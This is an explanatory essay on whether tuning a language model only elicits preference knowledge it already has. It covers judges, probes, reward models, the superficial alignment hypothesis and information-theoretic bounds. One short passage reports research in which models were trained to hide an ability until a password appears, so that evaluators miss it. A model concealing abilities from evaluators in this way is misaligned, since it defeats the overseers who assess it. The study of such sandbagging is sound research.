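# Whether tuning only elicits what a capable model already knows about human preferences

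## How language models are made to judge what people prefer

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and gives a probability to each word, or piece of a word, that might come next. The models behind chatbots can also act as judges. Given a request and two answers, they can predict which answer people would like better. Developers want these predictions for evaluation, because paying people to compare thousands of answers is slow and expensive. They also want them for training, where the predictions replace human preferences in steering another model towards answers that people like.

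A developer who wants a language model to judge what people prefer can simply ask it, or can first train it on human choices. Training often makes the model a more accurate judge. The reason is not obvious, because the model may already have learned a lot about human preferences from the many book reviews, forum arguments and thank-you notes in its original training data.

### Pretraining and post-training

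Training has two broad stages. In the first, pretraining, the network processes an enormous body of text and adjusts its weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, to better predict each next word. The resulting base model continues text, so it may follow a question with an answer or with four more questions, as if the text came from an exam paper. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) point out in *Direct Preference Optimization* that pretraining text comes from people with many different goals and levels of skill, not all of them worth imitating. In their example, half of people hold a misconception, and a useful model should contain information about it without asserting it in half of its answers.

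Post-training is all the training that follows pretraining. Rafailov and colleagues describe the usual sequence, called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Developers first fine-tune the base model on good example answers. They then have the model write pairs of answers, ask people to choose between them, and train a second model to predict the choices. Finally, they use reinforcement learning to adjust the first model's weights towards answers that the second model scores highly, with a penalty for drifting far from the starting point. Researchers disagree about how much post-training adds to pretraining. According to the superficial alignment hypothesis, it adds little beyond a style of answering.

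Tuning a judge means changing a model's weights, or adding small trained parts to it, using data from the judging task. An "untuned" judge hasn't been trained on that task, but most models used as judges have already been through general post-training, which often includes training on human preferences. Few experiments compare a tuned judge with a true base model.

### What a preference pair looks like

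Suppose someone asks a chatbot, "My flight leaves at 7 a.m. and the airport is forty minutes away. When should I get up?" Answer A reads, "Around 4 a.m. That leaves half an hour to get ready, forty minutes on the road and nearly two hours at the airport." Answer B reads, "It depends on many factors, such as traffic and queues. Plan ahead and allow plenty of time." A rater picks A. The request, the two answers and the label "A" make up one preference pair.

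The label records that the rater preferred A, but not why. A may have won because it gave a time, because it showed the arithmetic, or because the rater dislikes being told to plan ahead. Lambert notes in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on the method, that the chosen answer is only better than the alternative shown, and that both may be wrong. Many rating screens let people say how strongly they prefer an answer, on a scale of five or eight points, but developers commonly reduce this to a plain A or B before training. Comparisons still have a great advantage, because telling a good answer from a bad one is much easier than writing a good one.

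### Asking the model

The simplest judge is zero-shot. The prompt contains a request, two answers to it and a question about which is better, and the model gives a verdict in its reply. The model gets no labelled examples and no tuning for the task.

Getting good judgments from an untuned model takes careful setup. In *LitBench*, Fein, Russo and colleagues (2025) tested judges on 2,480 pairs of short stories from a Reddit writing forum, with each pair labelled by which story received more upvotes. They asked each judge to explain its reasoning before naming a winner. They ran every pair twice, swapping the order of the stories, because language models tend to favour an answer based on its position in the prompt. They also wrote several prompts by hand, tried them on 500 labelled pairs and kept the one that did best. That last step matters for any comparison with tuning, because it means human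 labels were used to choose even the "zero-shot" judge's prompt.

Asking a model which answer is better can fail badly. One section of the LLMBar benchmark pairs answers so that the worse one looks better on the surface. In *Opening LLM Judges*, Mukherjee and Sitaram (2026) asked 50 openly available models for verdicts on that section, with each pair shown in both orders. The models agreed with the human labels 45.6% of the time, less often than random guessing would.

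Few-shot prompting adds a few labelled preference pairs to the prompt before the pair to be judged, and the model picks up the pattern from them. The weights don't change, so the examples have no effect once the prompt is gone. A few pairs can show, for instance, that these raters want short answers or that the verdict should be a single letter.

### Reading the model's activations

A linear probe is a simple classifier that takes a model's activations as input instead of the answer the model gives. Activations are the long lists of numbers that each layer produces as the model processes text. The model's weights stay fixed while the probe is trained.

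*Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models* (2026) describes a typical method. Researchers run the model on a request with the preferred answer, then with the rejected answer, and record the activations at the last token each time. They subtract the second set of activations from the first. After collecting many such differences, they add a copy of each with its sign flipped and the opposite label, and fit a logistic regression. The regression assigns a weight to each number in the difference, so that the weighted sum tends to be positive when the rejected answer's activations are subtracted from the preferred answer's.

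Probes recover human preferences from models' activations with widely varying accuracy. Kirin (2026), in *Reading Human Preference from Looped Transformer Internal States*, fitted one on 32,000 pairs of chatbot replies, using 2,048 activations per reply from a small model. It picked the preferred reply in 61.5% of 8,000 new pairs, while always choosing the longer reply would have scored 51.8%. Mukherjee and Sitaram report much higher accuracy on LLMBar, where probes on the same 50 models whose verdicts fell below chance reached 84.6%. But picking the shorter answer already scores 79.9% on that benchmark, so a probe could do well by measuring length. After Mukherjee and Sitaram removed the influence of length and eight other surface features, the probes still scored 68.6%, against 50.7% for probes trained on shuffled labels. So these models contained some information about human preference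 that was missing from their verdicts. Mukherjee and Sitaram leave open whether the models use that information when they produce a verdict.

Probe results in general deserve some suspicion. The first version of Kirin's paper reported 95.2% for a more elaborate classifier on the same activations, but the preferred reply always came first in that test, and the classifier had learned to favour the first reply. It got 64.7% when it was scored with the replies in both orders.

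### Tuning a reward model

The fourth method is to tune the model on preference pairs to make it a reward model, which takes a request and one answer and outputs a single score. Builders usually start from a language model that has had some post-training and add a small layer that turns its final activations into the score. Training then adjusts the weights so that preferred answers score higher than rejected ones.

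To get from scores to preferences, most reward models rely on a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952:

P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(r_A − r_B), where sigmoid(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

Here r_A and r_B are the scores of the two answers. If the answer about the 4 a.m. alarm (A) scores 1.2 and the vague one (B) scores 0.2, the gap is 1.0. Sigmoid(1.0) is about 0.73, so the model predicts that people will choose A about 73% of the time, compared with 50% if the scores were equal.

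Training minimises the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the rater's choice. If the rater chose A, the penalty in this example is −log 0.73, or about 0.31. If the rater chose B, the penalty is −log 0.27, or about 1.31, and the weights change more, to narrow the gap between the two scores. The formula uses only the difference between the scores, so 101.2 and 100.2 would give the same 73%. This is why *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a treatise on the theory of deep learning, warns against reading a raw score as an absolute measure of quality.

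Kirin points out that a linear probe fitted on the differences between replies' activations effectively scores each reply separately and subtracts the scores, as the Bradley–Terry formula does. The probe amounts to a reward model in which only the last layer is trained. Full tuning also trains the layers below, so it can change the activations, which a probe can only read.

LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, lies between the two. It freezes the original weights, adds the product of two very thin matrices to a weight matrix, and trains only the thin matrices. A square weight matrix with 4,096 rows holds about 16.8 million numbers, while two thin matrices eight numbers wide hold about 65,000 in total. There are therefore far fewer numbers to train, but the tuning still changes what happens inside the network.

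With the same number of human labels for each method, Mukherjee and Sitaram found average accuracies of 55.0% for asking the model, 63.4% for a probe and 72.4% for LoRA. But more tuning does not always help. When they tuned all the weights of a judge with 24 billion parameters on 3,349 labels, it scored 65.9%, compared with 70.0% for the same judge without tuning and 75.3% for a probe. They used a standard recipe without adjusting it, so this is evidence that tuning can go wrong, but only weak evidence about what careful tuning can achieve. *Improving Preference Extraction In LLMs By Identifying Latent Knowledge Through Classifying Probes* (2025) also reports cases where probes beat fine-tuning of the same model when labels were scarce.

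### How accurate a judge can be

Guessing between two answers is right half the time, so an accuracy of 60% is only ten points better than chance. Judges also can't reach 100% when people disagree about which answer is better. In the worked example, the 73% means that about 27 people in 100 will choose the vague answer.

Disagreement among raters limits how high a judge can score. Suppose each rater matches the majority view 80% of the time, independently of the others. Two raters would both match the majority 64% of the time (0.8 × 0.8) and both depart from it 4% of the time (0.2 × 0.2), so they would agree 68% of the time. A judge that always predicts the majority view correctly would agree with any one rater 80% of the time. A judge can therefore agree with people more often than they agree with each other without being superhuman. That judge would score 100% if the labels were majority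 votes, but 80% if each label came from one rater.

These quantities are easy to confuse in published figures. On MT-Bench, a set of chatbot answers that people compared, raters agree with one another 64.6% of the time, but a probe in Mukherjee and Sitaram's study matched the labels 75.6% of the time. They state that agreement between raters does not limit how accurate a judge can be. *Designing a Robust LLM-Based Evaluation System for Agentic AI in Drug Discovery* (2026) also found that a model agreed with the majority vote of its human raters more than the raters agreed with one another in pairs. It cautions that the comparison is uneven because a majority vote averages out individual quirks.

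Real comparisons vary in difficulty, but the 80% example assumes they are all equally hard. If raters are unanimous on half the pairs in a test and evenly split on the other half, two raters agree 75% of the time. The best possible judge also matches a single rater only 75% of the time, so it has no advantage over a human rater. How far a judge falls short of the best possible score therefore depends on how disagreement is spread across pairs, and few datasets collect enough votes per pair to show this.

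For *TASTE*, Zhu, Hirsch and colleagues (2026) collected five votes per comparison from professional designers judging computer-generated graphic designs. A single designer agreed with the panel's majority 74.1% of the time. None of the nine existing models they tested got above 55%, and a small network trained on the designers' choices reached 61.1%. People may disagree more about typography than about written answers, but the network's accuracy looks better compared with a single designer's 74.1% than with a perfect score.

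People also disagree with themselves. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten participants repeated 75 comparisons of chatbot answers after three days and preferred the same answer 68.0% of the time. They were more consistent when they had first called one answer much better (73.9%) than when they had called it slightly better (58.6%). The sample is small, but the result fits the argument in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) that some labels record a stable preference and others record a choice by someone who had no preference. A judge cannot predict the second kind of label, however much it has learned.

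Even so, a gap remains between tuned judges and those that are only asked. In Fein and colleagues' test on Reddit stories, a Llama model with 8 billion parameters agreed with the upvotes 58% of the time when asked without tuning. A Llama model of the same size, tuned on 43,827 earlier pairs of stories from the same forum, reached 78%. The strongest judge that was only asked, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, reached 73%. These accuracy figures fit two explanations. The pairs may have taught the small model what the forum's readers enjoy, or it may have already learned this from Reddit text in pretraining and needed the pairs only to direct its output.

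A tuned judge may beat an untuned one because the labels gave it new information about people's preferences, or only because tuning brought out information the model already had.

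## The argument that tuning only elicits, premise by premise

Some researchers hold that tuning does little more than bring out what a model learned in pretraining. They call this elicitation, which means getting a model to use knowledge or ability it already has. Applied to human preferences, the idea leads to an argument with three premises:

1. Representation: a capable base model already represents what people prefer.
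2. Scarcity: tuning data are too few to teach preferences afresh, so they only select among representations the model already has.
3. Reach: whatever tuning selects, some prompt, or some way of reading the model's activations, could also reach.

If all three are true, no tuned model can beat the best use of the same model untuned.

The conclusion treats a model as having a fixed amount of latent preference knowledge, meaning knowledge of human preferences that it may not show when simply asked. This amount would set an elicitation ceiling, a limit on every tuned version of the model. Once a developer's judge reached the ceiling, even a million more labels would not improve it.

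### Who relies on which premise

The premises appear separately in the literature, and someone who relies on one of them need not accept the conclusion.

In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) tuned large language models on labels from smaller models. The large models almost always did better than their small supervisors. The researchers appeal to representation to explain why this is possible. They reason that a model that can write complicated code should also know whether the code does what the user asked, so the supervisor only has to elicit that knowledge. They also offer some support for reach, since putting five labelled examples in the prompt became competitive with fine-tuning for the largest models on seven language tasks. But those tasks did not include predicting human preferences, and Burns and colleagues suspect that many had appeared in the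 pretraining data in some form, which would help prompting more than fine-tuning.

In *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025) extend the representation premise to helpfulness, truthfulness and mathematical correctness. They argue that pretrained models represent these concepts so richly that post-training shouldn't need to teach much about them. When reviewing earlier work, they make the stronger claim that post-training "does not add much". One reason they give is that base models, given enough attempts at each problem, solve as many problems as their post-trained versions do.

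Clymer, Baker and colleagues (2023) give the clearest statement of the scarcity premise in *Generalization Analogies (GENIES)*. They point out that fine-tuning data make up a tiny share of a language model's training data, and they read earlier studies as evidence that fine-tuning teaches no new concepts or knowledge. Later in the paper they allow for exceptions. Tuning might teach new facts and skills, and they found signs that it builds new circuits for some algorithmically simple tasks.

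In *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024) dispute both the representation and scarcity premises as general claims about post-training. They fine-tuned base models on increasing numbers of examples and classified the remaining mistakes. On mathematics and multi-step questions, formatting improved quickly and levelled off after about 100 examples, while reasoning kept improving with more. They call the view that post-training mostly teaches style "at best, an over-simplification". But their tasks had checkable answers, so the results don't directly show how much tuning teaches about preferences.

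In *Elicitation, the simplest way to understand post-training*, a 2025 essay in the newsletter Interconnects, Lambert rejects the word "superficial" but defends elicitation. Lambert compares a base model to a Formula 1 car, whose chassis and engine stay much the same all season while the team finds large gains in aerodynamics. Lambert grants that post-training can teach new skills and that it is hard to know when a skill is entirely new. Like Raghavendra and colleagues, Lambert thinks post-training can change a model a great deal. They differ mainly over how much of the change was latent beforehand.

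### Can a prompt reach whatever tuning reaches?

The reach premise is the only one of the three that researchers have tried to settle with mathematics. *Eliciting Fine-Tuned Transformer Capabilities via Inference-Time Techniques* (2025) comes closest to proving it. The paper proves that a base model can approximate its fine-tuned version through prompting alone, within a stated margin of error, if it has unlimited computing power and a prompt that contains the fine-tuning dataset. The untuned model then has every label the tuned one had, so the theorem shows that a prompt can supply the information instead of the weights, but not that the model never needed it.

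Other results count against the premise. In *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning*, Genewein, Ruoss and colleagues (2025) trained small networks to predict coin flips. Each training sequence came from a coin with its own randomly chosen bias, so the networks learned to estimate the bias from the flips so far. The researchers then tried to adapt the networks to a single coin that comes up heads 20% of the time. In theory, a long enough run of typical flips from that coin will do this, because it moves the network's estimate to 20%.

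Next they tried a mixture of two coins, one that lands heads 20% of the time and one that lands heads 80% of the time. An ideal predictor allows for both coins until the flips show which one is being tossed. After ten heads in a row, it should give the next head a probability of about 80%, because neither coin lands heads more often than that. A predictor that allows for every possible bias gives about 92%. A prompt can push this predictor's estimate towards one value but can't restrict it to exactly two possible biases. None of the prompts the researchers tuned reached the best possible performance on the mixture, but tuning all the weights and LoRA both did.

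*When Do Prompting and Prefix-Tuning Work?*, by Petrov, Torr and Bibi, gives a more general result about the transformer, the type of network behind most language models. It shows that adding even an optimised prefix to the input is strictly less flexible than full fine-tuning. Unlike fine-tuning, a prefix cannot change how the model divides its attention among the parts of the text that follows it.

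So the reach premise is false as a claim about all tasks, but it could still be true of human preferences. Language models are trained on a great deal of text about people with divided tastes, so they may handle a mixture of two kinds of reader much better than a network trained on coin flips handles a mixture of two coins. Genewein and colleagues acknowledge that it is hard to say what would count as a truly new task for a frontier model.

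Their experiments also show that even when a prompt does match tuning, this does not prove that pretraining supplied the knowledge. They also tested soft prompts, which are lists of numbers fed to the network in place of words and adjusted by training. They tuned each soft prompt on 256,000 sequences. With one of these in front of its input, a transformer with random weights and no pretraining predicted the coin flips quite well. It had no knowledge of coins to elicit, so what it needed for the task must have come through the tuned prompt.

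### Three versions of the conclusion

People who say that tuning only elicits may mean any of three things.

The most modest version of the claim is that, in practice, tuning mostly elicits what a model already knows. This is a generalisation about the datasets and methods developers use, and it can hold despite many exceptions. Lambert's essay defends a similar claim.

A bolder version of the argument is that a good prompt will match tuning once models are capable enough. If so, the gap between prompting and tuning should shrink as models improve. To test this, researchers have to prompt and tune the same model, then repeat the comparison with better models. Fein and colleagues' comparison of a tuned Llama with a prompted Claude can't settle this, because it doesn't show how well a tuned Claude would have done.

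The boldest version of the argument is the elicitation ceiling, the claim that no training can take a model beyond its latent knowledge. One clear counterexample would refute this claim, but only if we could establish what the model knew before training.

### What it means for a model to know a preference

"Knows" has at least five senses here. In rising order of generosity, a model knows which answer people prefer if:

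- it picks that answer when asked;
- it picks that answer under the best possible prompt;
- a probe can recover the preference from its activations;
- it picks that answer after slight tuning;
- it picks that answer after any amount of tuning.

A model can know something in one sense and not in another. Mukherjee and Sitaram's probes, for instance, picked up preferences that the models' own verdicts missed. Wen and colleagues gave Llama base models a highly optimised prompt, and the models' accuracy was often still no better than guessing. With correct labels to learn from, a Llama base model reached 92% on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions. The base models therefore knew almost nothing about which claims were true if knowledge is measured by prompting, but nearly all of it if knowledge is measured by tuning.

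Probes and fine-tuning can also give different results. Across several language tasks, Burns and colleagues got 72% accuracy from probes and 82% from fine-tuning, using correct labels for both. Their probes used only the model's final activations. The knowledge behind the extra ten points may already have been in the model in a form a linear probe can't detect, or fine-tuning may have created it.

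*Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* reports that training only 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters can recover up to half of the performance gap between a pretrained model and a fully tuned one. A change that small could hardly store a whole new skill, which suggests that the pretrained model already had much of the ability.

Failing to find knowledge is weak evidence that it is missing. Hofstätter, Van Der Weij and colleagues (2025), in *The Elicitation Game*, note that people have often drawn unsuspected abilities out of models, sometimes long after release. To study the problem, they trained models to hide an ability until the prompt contained a password. An evaluator without the password could try many sensible prompts and wrongly conclude that the model lacked the ability.

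This pushes researchers towards the more generous senses of "know", but the more generous the sense, the more human labels they use to find out what the model "already" knew.

### When the ceiling is true by definition

If a model counts as knowing whatever it can do after any amount of tuning, the elicitation ceiling means only that no tuned model can do better than the best tuned model. That is true, but it doesn't explain where the ability came from. Even if a million labels turned a model from a poor judge into an excellent one, a defender of the ceiling could reply that the model had known all along.

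Burns and colleagues come close to this definition. They use the strong model's accuracy after tuning on correct labels as the upper limit in their experiments, and they say this should intuitively correspond to "everything the strong model knows". The limit suits their purpose of measuring how well a strong model can perform when tuned on worse labels. But it can't show whether the model learned anything from the correct labels, because it counts anything learned from them as prior knowledge.

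A similar problem affects the idea that a model "could already produce" the right output. Li and Liu (2026), in *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*, point out that language models assign some probability to a vast range of texts, so this standard is far too easy to meet. It is even easier for a judge to meet, because the verdict is a single letter. A model that chooses between A and B at random can produce the right verdict on any pair, though not reliably.

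Li and Liu also set out the mathematics of reinforcement learning with a penalty for drifting from the starting model. Applied to a judge's two possible verdicts, the ideal result of that training is:

log[q(A) / q(B)] = log[p(A) / p(B)] + [R(A) − R(B)] / β

Here p is a verdict's probability before training, q is its probability afterwards, R is its reward, and β sets the strength of the penalty. The reward can account for all of a judge's improvement, even though the formula seems to favour elicitation because training only reweights verdicts the model could already give. For example, if a judge has no information about which answer people prefer, p(A) and p(B) are both 0.5 and the first term on the right is zero, leaving only the reward term. With a reward of 1 for the correct verdict, A, a reward of 0 for the wrong one, and a β of 0.5, the right-hand side equals 2 and the probability of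 A rises to 0.88.

For these reasons, a real test of the ceiling has to fix the elicitation effort in advance. Li and Liu propose judging what a model can reach relative to a particular base model, sampling method, evaluation signal and computing budget. Clymer and colleagues set a limit of this kind when they estimate a model's capability from its accuracy after tuning on at most 650 examples of the target task.

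A fair test of ways to build a preference judge could give every method the same labels and a compute limit agreed beforehand. One team would use the labels to choose a prompt, another to fit a probe, and a third to tune the weights. The three resulting systems would then judge new pairs. If the tuned system did best, someone who thinks tuning only elicits existing knowledge could still argue that a longer search would have found a better prompt. Running the longer search would test that claim.

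### Selecting, informing and improving

Even a fair win for tuning would leave open what the tuning had done. There are three possibilities.

Tuning may select a judgement the model can already make. A model may be able to tell which of two answers is shorter, more polite or more specific, without any indication of which quality the raters care about. The raters' labels can direct it to that quality.

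Tuning may also supply information the model lacks. Suppose a company's customers prefer answers that match its refund policy, which the company wrote after the model's pretraining ended. The model can compare an answer with a policy, but it didn't learn the terms of this one in pretraining.

Tuning may instead improve the computation a model uses to judge an answer. A model may know that people want a correct proof, and have all the mathematics it needs to check one, yet lose track of the argument halfway through. Training could make it a better checker without teaching it anything new about what people want.

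One way to tell these explanations apart is to add the missing material to the untuned model's prompt. If one sentence, such as "prefer the more specific answer", is enough for it to match the tuned model, tuning selected a judgement. If it needs the whole refund policy, tuning supplied information. If no added text is enough, tuning probably improved the model's computation. The test should let the untuned model reason at length, because some of its failures may come only from having to answer too quickly.

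Selection requires information, and we can calculate how much. The ceiling argument depends on assuming that selection adds none.

### Choosing one rule out of 1,024

Suppose a model understands 1,024 rules for comparing answers, such as preferring the shorter one, the more formal one or the one with an example. A group of people follows exactly one of these rules, and nothing in pretraining indicates which. Finding it takes log₂(1,024) = 10 bits of information, because ten halvings reduce 1,024 possibilities to one.

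A label that says which of two answers people preferred provides at most one bit on average, and a full bit only when half of the remaining rules favour each answer. So the model needs at least ten perfect labels on average, and ten are enough only if someone chooses the pairs well. If each rule is equally likely to favour either answer in a pair, about one wrong rule will typically remain after ten labels. Twenty labels will almost always leave only the right one.

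A lucky label can eliminate many more rules. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (Donoway, Joren and colleagues, 2026) describes cases in which a single example rules out every hypothesis but one. Here, that could happen with a pair where one rule favours answer A and the other 1,023 favour B. If people choose A, only the first rule remains. But the chance of that is 1 in 1,024, and otherwise the label eliminates just one rule. Such a pair provides only about 0.01 bits on average, so lucky cases don't lower the ten-label minimum.

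Real labels contain mistakes. If each is right 75% of the time, with errors falling at random, it provides at most

1 + 0.75 log₂(0.75) + 0.25 log₂(0.25) ≈ 0.189 bits.

Ten bits then require at least 10 / 0.189 labels, or about 53. This is a theoretical minimum, and a real training method would probably need more.

This arithmetic weakens the scarcity premise. Fein and colleagues tuned their story judge on 43,827 pairs. If those labels were also right 75% of the time, they could provide up to about 8,300 bits, or roughly a kilobyte. The premise is right to the extent that a kilobyte is far too little to teach a model English or the idea of a plot twist, but it is plenty to record what a particular forum enjoys. Even 650 labels of that quality, the most that Clymer and colleagues allow, could provide about 120 bits, enough for twelve separate choices among 1,024 rules. These are upper limits,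 since labels can repeat one another or contain no pattern. Donoway and colleagues show that a model learns nothing general from random labels, however many it gets.

Many researchers would still call the 1,024-rules case elicitation. *Bits That Count*, a 2026 study that uses Donoway and colleagues' measure of information, finds that eliciting an ability takes orders of magnitude less information than teaching one, and sometimes only a few bits from a single example. Ten bits is tiny on that scale, and "elicitation" fairly describes where the model's concepts came from, because it had understood all 1,024 rules since pretraining. But the model learned which rule these people follow from the labels, and without them it could only guess.

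A defender of the ceiling can answer that a prompt would have worked just as well, because the untuned model will judge as accurately as the tuned one if it is told to prefer the answer with an example. That is true, but someone has to choose that prompt from 1,024, one for each rule, and choosing the right one takes the same ten bits of information. The prompt's writer could get those bits from labels or by asking the people what they like, but not from the model.

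## The superficial alignment hypothesis and how little information tuning adds

The scarcity premise is that there is too little tuning data to teach a model preferences from scratch. Its best-known support is the superficial alignment hypothesis, which Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) proposed in *LIMA*. The hypothesis is that a model's "knowledge and capabilities are learnt almost entirely during pretraining", and that post-training teaches it which of the many formats in its pretraining text to use with people. They reasoned that, if so, a rather small set of examples should be enough to turn a base model into a good assistant.

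### A thousand examples

They tested this by fine-tuning a Llama base model with 65 billion parameters on 1,000 requests with good answers, without reinforcement learning or preference pairs. Most of the examples came from Stack Exchange, wikiHow and a Reddit writing forum, and the researchers wrote 200 of the answers themselves.

Crowd workers then compared the tuned model's answers to 300 new requests with answers from other systems. They rated its answer as equal or better in 43% of comparisons with GPT-4 and 65% of comparisons with DaVinci003, an OpenAI model trained with human feedback. They also tended to prefer its answers to those from the same base model tuned on 52,000 examples.

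More data of the same kind didn't seem to help. When Zhou and colleagues tuned a smaller Llama model on up to 16 times as many forum answers, ChatGPT's ratings of its replies stayed flat. Filtering the forum answers for quality and style did help, raising the average rating by half a point on a six-point scale.

The filtering relied on human preferences. From Stack Exchange, the researchers took only top answers with a score of at least 10, and they dropped answers that were very short, very long or written in the first person. They picked the Reddit stories by hand from the most upvoted posts. So the 1,000 examples contained a good deal of information about what people like, although nobody had labelled any preference pairs.

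A thousand examples is also more text than it sounds. The examples contained about 750,000 tokens, the words and pieces of words that a model reads. Even if a language model could compress them to two bits per token, they would take up 1.5 million bits, or nearly 190 kilobytes.

### Three examples and no tuning

Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023), in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, measured how post-training changes the text a model produces. They took a Llama-2 chat model's answers to 1,000 requests. For each token in an answer, they gave the base version of the model the text up to that point and checked how highly it ranked the chat model's choice. The base model ranked that token first 77.7% of the time and in its top three 92.2% of the time. The tokens it ranked lower were mostly stylistic, such as "However", "Thank" and the openings of safety warnings.

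These percentages overstate how superficial post-training is. The base model was continuing an answer that the chat model had begun, so it benefited from every earlier choice the chat model had made. The share of changed tokens is also a poor measure of how much the changes matter. If two judges write the same 200-word comparison of two answers but one concludes "A" and the other "B", more than 99% of their words match even though their verdicts are opposite.

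Lin and colleagues then tried to get the same results without any tuning. They gave base models a 1,011-token prompt containing general instructions and three example answers. GPT-4 and ChatGPT scored the replies from 1 to 5 on qualities such as helpfulness, clarity and safety. With this prompt, the Mistral-7B base model averaged 4.63, against 4.44 for its tuned version. The largest Llama-2 base model averaged 4.74, against 4.67 for its chat version. The smallest scored lower than its chat version, at 4.33 against 4.47.

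The prompt worked partly because Lin and colleagues already knew what people like. They had noticed that people often disliked a base model's replies to ordinary few-shot prompts, even when they contained no errors, and that ChatGPT's replies were better organised and more engaging. So they rewrote their example answers in that style. With plain examples and no general instructions, the smallest Llama-2 model had averaged only 3.18. Lin and colleagues presume that ChatGPT uses so many lists because human feedback rewarded lists. If they are right, their prompt contained preferences that OpenAI had collected from people at some expense. A base model could follow those preferences when given a prompt of about 670 words, but that doesn't mean it would have arrived at them without the prompt.

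The result is also less general than it first appeared. *Is In-Context Learning Sufficient for Instruction Following in LLMs?*, a 2024 follow-up, reports that the same prompt still performs worse than fine-tuning on MT-Bench, especially with more capable base models. Adding carefully chosen examples narrows the gap. Lin and colleagues also say that tuning may still be necessary for coding, mathematics and agents.

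### Accuracy that keeps rising

If tuning only taught a format, accuracy should level off once the model had learned the format. Raghavendra and colleagues found that it kept rising. They tuned Llama and Mistral base models on up to 10,000 examples of mathematics, coding, instruction following and multi-step questions. Accuracy roughly followed a power law:

accuracy ∝ D^(1/b)

Here D is the number of examples and b is a constant fitted to each model and task. If b were 5, every doubling of the data would multiply accuracy by 2^(1/5), or about 1.15. The law must break down before accuracy reaches 100%, but it fits the results well over the range tested.

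Zhou and colleagues saw a plateau where Raghavendra and colleagues saw a steady rise, perhaps partly because the two groups measured success differently. Raghavendra and colleagues tuned one copy of Llama-3 8B on the 1,000 LIMA examples and another on 1,000 problems from GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics questions. The LIMA copy got 14.7% of new GSM8K problems right, and the GSM8K copy got 46.5%. They then used GPT-4o to judge which copy's replies were better, with the comparison prompt from *LIMA*. GPT-4o rated the LIMA copy better 84.4% of the time and the GSM8K copy better 0.24% of the time.

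A model's ratings from an AI judge can therefore stop improving while the model still has a lot to learn about the task. The comparison also shows that a zero-shot judge can make serious errors when choosing between a chatty answer and a correct one. GPT-4o did better on multi-step questions, preferring the more accurate copy 57% of the time and the LIMA copy 20%.

Raghavendra and colleagues also tested whether tuning could add facts. They collected 100 news events from after Llama-3 8B's pretraining data ended. For each event they wrote a direct question, such as which artist had the most-streamed song of 2023 on Spotify, and a question that needed one more step, such as who that artist's father is. They tuned the base model on the direct questions and their answers. Its accuracy on the two-step questions, which it hadn't seen, rose from 12% to 37%. The accuracy of a copy first trained in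 multi-step reasoning rose from 27% to 55%.

So tuning can supply information that pretraining did not. But the copy trained in reasoning did better on the two-step questions when the researchers put the event in the prompt instead, reaching 71%.

### What a new output layer can carry

Rising accuracy doesn't show which part of an improvement is superficial. In *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment*, Chen, Perin and colleagues (2025) tried to separate the superficial part from the rest by where the changes occur in the network. A language model's last step multiplies its final activations by a matrix W to get a score for every possible next token. Chen and colleagues call a change superficial if it can be made in W alone, because it then affects which words the model picks but not how it processes the text.

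They froze all the other layers of a Llama-2 base model and trained an addition to W to bring the model's next-token probabilities as close as possible to those of the Llama-2 chat model. Then they compared this hybrid with the base and chat models. The table gives the results for the 7- and 13-billion-parameter versions.

| Test | Base | Base with new output layer | Chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K accuracy, 7B | 3.7% | 14.0% | 23.0% |
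| GSM8K accuracy, 13B | 6.6% | 22.6% | 32.4% |
| True and informative answers on TruthfulQA, 7B | 34% | 66% | 68% |
| True and informative answers on TruthfulQA, 13B | 23% | 55% | 71% |
| Harmful replies to harmful requests, 7B | 66% | 0% | 0% |
| Harmful replies to harmful requests, 13B | 80% | 0% | 0% |

The new output layer recovered all of the improvement in safety, but on average only 58% of the improvement in mathematics and 78% in truthfulness. Chen and colleagues conclude that post-training is largely but not entirely superficial.

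One of their examples shows how small the remaining part can look in the text. A customer buys pastries costing $204, $160 and $330. The hybrid sets out the sum in the chat model's tidy style but gets $894, while the chat model correctly gets $694. Given the chat model's working, the base model would still have started the total with an 8, and by Lin and colleagues' count that difference is one changed token in a long answer.

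Chen and colleagues' definition has two weaknesses as a test of the scarcity premise. First, a change can be "superficial" without being small, because the output layer is large. In Llama-2 7B it has about 131 million parameters, enough to hold a great deal of new information. Second, a change deeper in the network may still be elicitation, because a small adjustment there might bring out an ability that the base model already has but rarely uses.

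The layers that change most during fine-tuning are not necessarily the ones that matter most. Zhao, Gong and colleagues (*A Layer-wise Analysis of Supervised Fine-Tuning*, 2026) found that fine-tuning alters the last layers far more than the middle ones. Yet a model scored 37.5% on GSM8K when they applied LoRA only to its middle layers, compared with 28% with standard LoRA.

### The length of the shortest program

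Examples, prompts and changed layers are hard to compare. Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026) convert them all to bits in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*.

They begin with a task, which consists of a range of inputs and a rule for scoring the outputs. In grade-school mathematics, a right answer scores 1 and a wrong one scores 0. A program's score on the task is its average over the inputs. Now choose a target score, δ. The complexity of the task at δ is the length of the shortest program that reaches it:

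C(T, δ) = the smallest length(P) such that score(P) ≥ δ

This program gets no outside help. To solve 90% of the mathematics problems, it would have to include everything needed to understand English, plan the steps and do the sums, so it would presumably be very long. The next step is to let the program use a pretrained model, whose weights are θ, without counting the weights towards its length:

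C(T, δ | θ) = the smallest length(P) such that score(P with θ) ≥ δ

The second program can be much shorter, because the model already handles English and arithmetic. The difference between the two lengths is the information the model contains about the task. If some program of at most b bits reaches the target δ, the model is "(b, δ)-adaptable" to the task. Under the superficial alignment hypothesis, a pretrained model can reach a high δ with a small b on many useful and complex tasks.

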